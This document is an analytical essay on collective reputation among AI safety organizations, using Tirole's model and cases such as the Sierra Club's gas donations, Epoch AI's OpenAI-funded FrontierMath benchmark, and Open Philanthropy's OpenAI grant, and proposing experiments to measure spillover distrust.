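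Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not which offices it met or which wording it proposed, so outsiders can't currently track whether legislators adopt its requests. Anthropic could publish its requests, and a lab that says it advocates the same things in private as in public should have little to lose by doing so. It would be especially useful to separate requests that would make a law stricter for Anthropic from those that would make it more lenient. If legislators kept adopting the stricter requests but stopped adopting the lenient ones, they would still be listening to the company but would no longer trust it where its interests were at stake.

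## Does one organization's conduct cost the others?

A congressional aide who stops trusting Anthropic's drafting still needs technical advice, and the obvious alternatives are evaluators such as METR and nonprofits such as Encode, which attacked the leaked bill. But if the aide thinks of them all as "the AI safety people", the aide may trust every one of them less because of something Anthropic did. This is an effect of collective reputation, which is what an audience believes about a whole group and applies to each member.

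### How suspicion spreads

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) was an early attempt to model this mathematically, with corruption as the main example. In each period, an employer meets an agent and offers either an important task or a less valuable one that cheating would harm less. Some agents never cheat and some always do. The rest, whom Tirole calls opportunists, weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the damage to their reputation. If an agent has cheated before, the employer may or may not have heard about it.

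Collective reputation matters when employers know some, but not all, of an agent's record. An employer who has heard nothing bad about an agent then has to guess from how other agents behave. Employers who knew every agent's full record would have no reason to think about the group, and agents would have no reason to protect the group's name if employers knew nothing about individuals.

The same reasoning works for an aide choosing whom to consult. Let *m* be the share of safety organizations that have misled officials, and let *x* be the chance that the aide would have heard about it. Among the organizations that look clean to her, the share that have misled someone is

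$$\frac{m(1-x)}{1-mx}$$

Suppose an aide hears about 30% of the organizations that have misled officials. If 10% of all organizations have done so, about 7% of those she has heard nothing bad about are guilty. If 40% have, the figure is 32%. An aide who will accept a risk of one in five would consult any group with no known misconduct in the first case and none in the second. In the second case, an honest group would gain nothing from its honesty, which Tirole calls a "low-yield investment" in a corrupt society. But if she heard about 90% of cases, only 6% of the groups with no known misconduct would be guilty even if 40% of all organizations had misled officials, and she could go on consulting them. Honest organizations therefore have a strong interest in making everyone's record easy to check, including their own.

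In the working-paper version, Tirole (1993) also shows how one bad period can do lasting damage. For a single period, the gain from cheating is so large that all the opportunists cheat. Their spoiled records then give them less reason to behave well. Newcomers arrive with clean records but can't prove that they weren't around earlier, so employers suspect them too. If agents leave the group slowly enough, the suspicion lasts so long that opportunists among the newcomers decide they may as well cheat, which confirms the employers' suspicion. The newcomers suffer for "the original sin of their elders" long after those elders have gone. One period of good behavior isn't enough to undo this, though Tirole cautions that this is an example, not a general result.

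A new AI nonprofit is better off than Tirole's newcomers because anyone can look up when it was founded. But safety organizations are worse off than the companies to which Tirole also applied the model, such as carmakers. A carmaker's customers don't know who built their car, but its managers can dismiss careless workers. Nobody can dismiss an organization from the AI safety community, though a large donor can do the nearest equivalent and stop funding it.

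Experiments support the idea that people carry distrust from one partner to the next. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts of the University of Texas and two colleagues, with nearly 12,000 participants. In ten studies, people played online games for cash with one partner and then decided whether to trust a different one. In the other eleven, participants read about situations such as asking a co-worker to keep a secret, learned whether the person had deserved their trust, and rated how much they would trust someone else in a similar situation.

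A bad experience lowered trust in the next person about twice as much as a good one raised it. Participants became especially wary if they had trusted the first partner and been exploited. But they did not become less trusting after playing with an algorithm, even one that kept all their money. Roberts's explanation is that people don't group algorithms together as they do people. The studies tested individuals, so they don't show that an aide misled by one organization would distrust another, but they do suggest that it matters whether she sees the two as the same kind of thing.

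### Money that came to light late

The Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, began taking money connected with Chesapeake Energy, a natural gas company, in 2007. In Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, executive director Michael Brune put the total at more than $26 million. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* put it at over $25 million, mostly from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The gifts were anonymous and paid for a campaign against coal, which competes with gas to fuel power stations. While the money was coming in, Brune's predecessor, Carl Pope, went on trips with McClendon to promote gas over coal.

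Brune took over in March 2010 and recommended that August that the club end the relationship. The board agreed, and by Brune's account it turned down another $30 million, a quarter of the club's annual budget. Chesapeake said the decision was mutual. The club didn't tell the public until February 2012. Corporate Crime Reporter, a newsletter that had been pressing the club for an interview, accused it of trying that same week to mislead its members about the money and then giving the story to TIME.

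Brune said the gifts had come with no conditions and had not influenced the club's position on gas. His claim has some support, since other environmentalists favored gas at the time, and the club's chairman still called it a "necessary transition fuel" in the memo that announced the end of the donations. But while the gifts were secret, members could not know whether they had influenced the club. *Not so strange bedfellows* (Adams, 2012) reported that some longtime members felt betrayed.

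Adams, who campaigns for nuclear power, also runs the blog Atomic Insights. A post there said fossil fuel donations to such groups were hardly surprising, and named Greenpeace, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Audubon as other examples. This is the clearest sign that the affair spread to other organizations, but it comes from an opponent who probably already distrusted them. The Sierra Club rewrote its rules on gifts and took a harder line on gas. Michael Bloomberg gave its coal campaign $50 million in 2011, before the story broke, so his gift doesn't show that donors forgave the club.

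Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a test of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, compared with 2% for the best earlier model. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support only around then. In January, someone complained in a LessWrong post that contributors had not known about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said that more than 60 mathematicians had worked on the problems and that most had expected only Epoch to use them.

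The nonprofit Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly and asked for it before the November announcement. But the contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

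Epoch's explanations also changed. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had apologized and mentioned a holdout set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen, which Epoch could use to check the company's results. Epoch later said that it was still finalizing this set and that OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, which outsiders couldn't check.

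Most of the criticism in the press fell on OpenAI. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI skeptic Gary Marcus attacking how the company had presented o3. Epoch doesn't publish what OpenAI paid. One outside estimate, based on job advertisements, put the cost of making the benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million.

Epoch recovered well with its donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Google DeepMind worked with it on a FrontierMath evaluation in 2026, and OpenAI commissioned more work, including an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch now promises to disclose sponsorship and data access. Because it doesn't advocate policies, it had less to lose with lawmakers than a campaigning group would.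 Nobody seems to have asked whether mathematicians became warier of other organizations that make AI tests.

### Ties that were public early

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools, launched publicly on July 16, 2024. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) pointed out that Gray Swan co-founder Dan Hendrycks also ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had helped draft SB 1047 and was co-sponsoring it. The article argued that Gray Swan seemed well placed to provide the audits the bill would require. It added that the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, so a single accusation involved a company, a nonprofit and the nonprofit's donor.

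On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Supporters then exaggerated the sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* credited Hendrycks with giving away about $20 million, but according to a correction in its footnote, the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

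The legislature passed the bill the following month, and Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing it, so there is no sign that the accusation decided the outcome. Hendrycks also avoided the same conflict later. That November, Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he held no equity in either company he advised and earned $1 a year from xAI and $12 from Scale AI. Giving up his stake after the accusation took away his critics' best argument within a week, though it is weaker evidence of sincerity than never having held one, because someone who cared only about appearances might do the same.

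The tie between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI was public from the start and caused a longer argument. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy said it expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

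Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have, so OpenAI must have wanted something else, most likely a reputation for safety. A commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted, so it didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval. Hoffman answered that he was thinking of newcomers to the subject a year later, who would see the grant as an endorsement. If other groups with the same donor kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, these newcomers would assume that everyone agreed.

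It is hard to tell whether Hoffman was right. Open Philanthropy's defenders say that OpenAI would have existed without the grant and that confidentiality prevents them from describing what Karnofsky achieved on the board. When OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research in 2023, one defender took this as proof that the grant had worked. The team reportedly never received its share, which makes that example much less convincing. Another defender thought the grant was probably the best Open Philanthropy had made, but saw its implied endorsement of OpenAI as the main drawback, because it may have led people who cared about safety to take jobs there. This defender believed their work affected the company far more than the $30 million did.

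### Plans that depended on lab promises

An organization can also depend on a lab without taking its money. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Oliver Habryka argued that the safety community had made a bad bet about three years earlier by putting most of its resources into if-then commitments from companies. Some people had instead wanted to ask governments to slow AI down directly. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and funding had gone into the commitments plan, which needed evaluators to run the tests and people in companies and governments to write the commitments.

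If he is right, Anthropic's policy change hurt people who had never worked for the company, because a failed test no longer had the agreed consequence. But 60% was his impression, and he offered no count of staff or grants. The person who had questioned the word "most" replied that a lot of effort had gone into understanding and reducing misalignment, for example at Redwood Research, and that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier.

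A METR employee also denied that the organization had taken many experienced researchers away from other safety work, saying only two or three of its staff had previously done technical safety research full-time. A critic responded by listing 14 METR people, including that employee, who had long been part of the community. The employee went through the names and said many had come from policy work, grantmaking or university. The critic eventually accepted that METR had not done much harm to the supply of technical researchers, but said Anthropic had done a great deal.

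The employee described METR's purpose as continuing to work out how dangerous AI systems are and explaining this neutrally. That work remains useful to lawmakers whatever Anthropic promises. Anthropic's reversal therefore did more damage to the strategy than to the organizations that had followed it. Karnofsky also doubted that calling for an immediate pause would have worked better. He thought the lack of political support for slowing AI counted even more heavily against the groups that had called for one.

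### Gaining from another organization's lapse

A broken promise can raise the standing of people who warned about it. After Anthropic changed its policy, someone who had disagreed with Habryka about scaling policies wrote that Habryka's view had held up better and promised to explain the mistake. This is the best evidence of a contrast effect because it comes from someone who had taken the other side, but it is only one person's view.

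Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed similar credit and told readers to judge his cynicism by how things turned out. One reader suspected "a retrodiction masquerading as a prediction" (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 a matter of trust*) and was right to ask where he had predicted the policy's failure. A critic who names a particular weakness in a policy and turns out to be right has shown good judgment. Listeners learn much less from someone who says that every company will break every promise, even though that person will often be right too.

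Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, reached a far larger audience in September 2026 when he resigned with a warning that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views and that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Leaving before the equity vested answers people who dismiss warnings from inside the labs as marketing, but it is mainly evidence that he was sincere. It is little help in judging whether Anthropic's own lapses made its critics more believable, and the view count doesn't measure how many people believed him.

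Some socialists had suspected safety advocates of serving the technology companies by exaggerating what AI could do. Astral Codex Ten argues that the advocates eased this suspicion by fighting those companies over SB 1047, and cites friendly coverage in the left-wing magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. The evidence is thin, because the author of the *Jacobin* article was himself an effective altruist, as the blog admits, and the editor of *Current Affairs* said that using AI tools had helped to change his mind. Still, the explanation makes sense, because a public fight makes it harder to believe that the advocates and the companies are secretly on the same side.

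### Why some organizations suffer more than others

| | The tie | How the public learned of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | Took about $26 million linked to a gas company | The press reported it more than four years after the gifts began | Some members felt betrayed, and the club had already refused further gifts |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI commissioned and owned its benchmark | Epoch named OpenAI in December 2024 and explained its access to the data in January 2025 | Most of the blame fell on OpenAI, and Epoch's largest donor gave more |
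| Dan Hendrycks | Held equity in a safety company while his nonprofit backed a bill | Critics reported it three days after the company's launch | He gave up the equity six days later |
| Open Philanthropy | Gave OpenAI $30 million and received a board seat | It announced the grant and its personal ties itself | Critics said it had endorsed OpenAI |

Secrecy did more harm than the size of the sums. The Sierra Club received about as much money as Open Philanthropy gave, but the Sierra Club's members had reason to ask whether it had deceived them, while Open Philanthropy's critics mostly questioned its judgment. That fits the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, in which trust never fully recovered after a lie. The two cases aren't perfectly comparable, because taking money from a company creates an obvious motive to please it and giving money does not.

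Quick disclosure can't undo an endorsement, though. Hendrycks could give up his shares, but Open Philanthropy couldn't take back whatever reputation its endorsement had given OpenAI. METR has the same problem with scaling policies, which it helped develop. Habryka had publicly doubted those policies, so their failure helped his reputation.

Outsiders also have reason to treat organizations that share staff as one group. Zico Kolter, another co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee, so a scandal at either organization would raise questions about the other. Embedded evaluators will create more of these ties by working inside the labs. Money can also link organizations, even when the donor discloses it, as Anthropic did with its gifts to Public First Action.

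These conclusions rest on a handful of cases that became known because someone wrote about them. The cases leave out groups that hid a tie successfully and groups whose disclosure interested nobody, so they can't show how often a hidden tie does harm.

### What evidence would settle the question

An experiment could separate the two effects. Participants would read that an AI evaluator had concealed payments it received from a lab, then say how much they trust a different safety nonprofit. Five groups would each read a different description of the nonprofit, in which it shares a donor with the evaluator, shares staff with it, has praised it, criticized it before the scandal, or has no connection with it. A sixth group, the control, would rate the same nonprofit after reading unrelated news. With about 400 people per group, the experiment could detect a difference of a fifth of a standard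 deviation, which is a small effect.

If trust in the unconnected nonprofit fell below the control group's level, one organization's conduct would be reducing trust in others even without a tie between them. If the earlier critic scored higher than in another control group, which read about the criticism but not the scandal, that would be a contrast effect. The researchers could also show some participants an independent audit of the nonprofit's record. Tirole's model predicts that the audit would reduce the damage, and that a newly founded nonprofit would escape most of the damage if participants knew it was new.

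Some evidence may already exist. American nonprofits report their total contributions in public tax filings, so researchers could check whether donations to other environmental groups fell after February 2012, and whether they fell more at groups that had taken gas money. Organizations that commission problems for AI tests could compare how many mathematicians accepted their invitations before and after January 2025.

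To learn whether one organization's conduct affects lawmakers' trust in the others, somebody would have to start collecting data before the next scandal. They could regularly survey congressional aides about how much they trust Anthropic, METR, Encode and the Center for AI Safety, and who they think funds each one. If Anthropic broke another promise and trust in METR fell mainly among aides who wrongly believed that Anthropic paid for METR's reviews, METR could regain much of that trust by explaining its funding. If trust fell just as far among aides who knew that Anthropic didn't pay, METR would need to show them more of its own record or persuade Anthropic to keep its promises.
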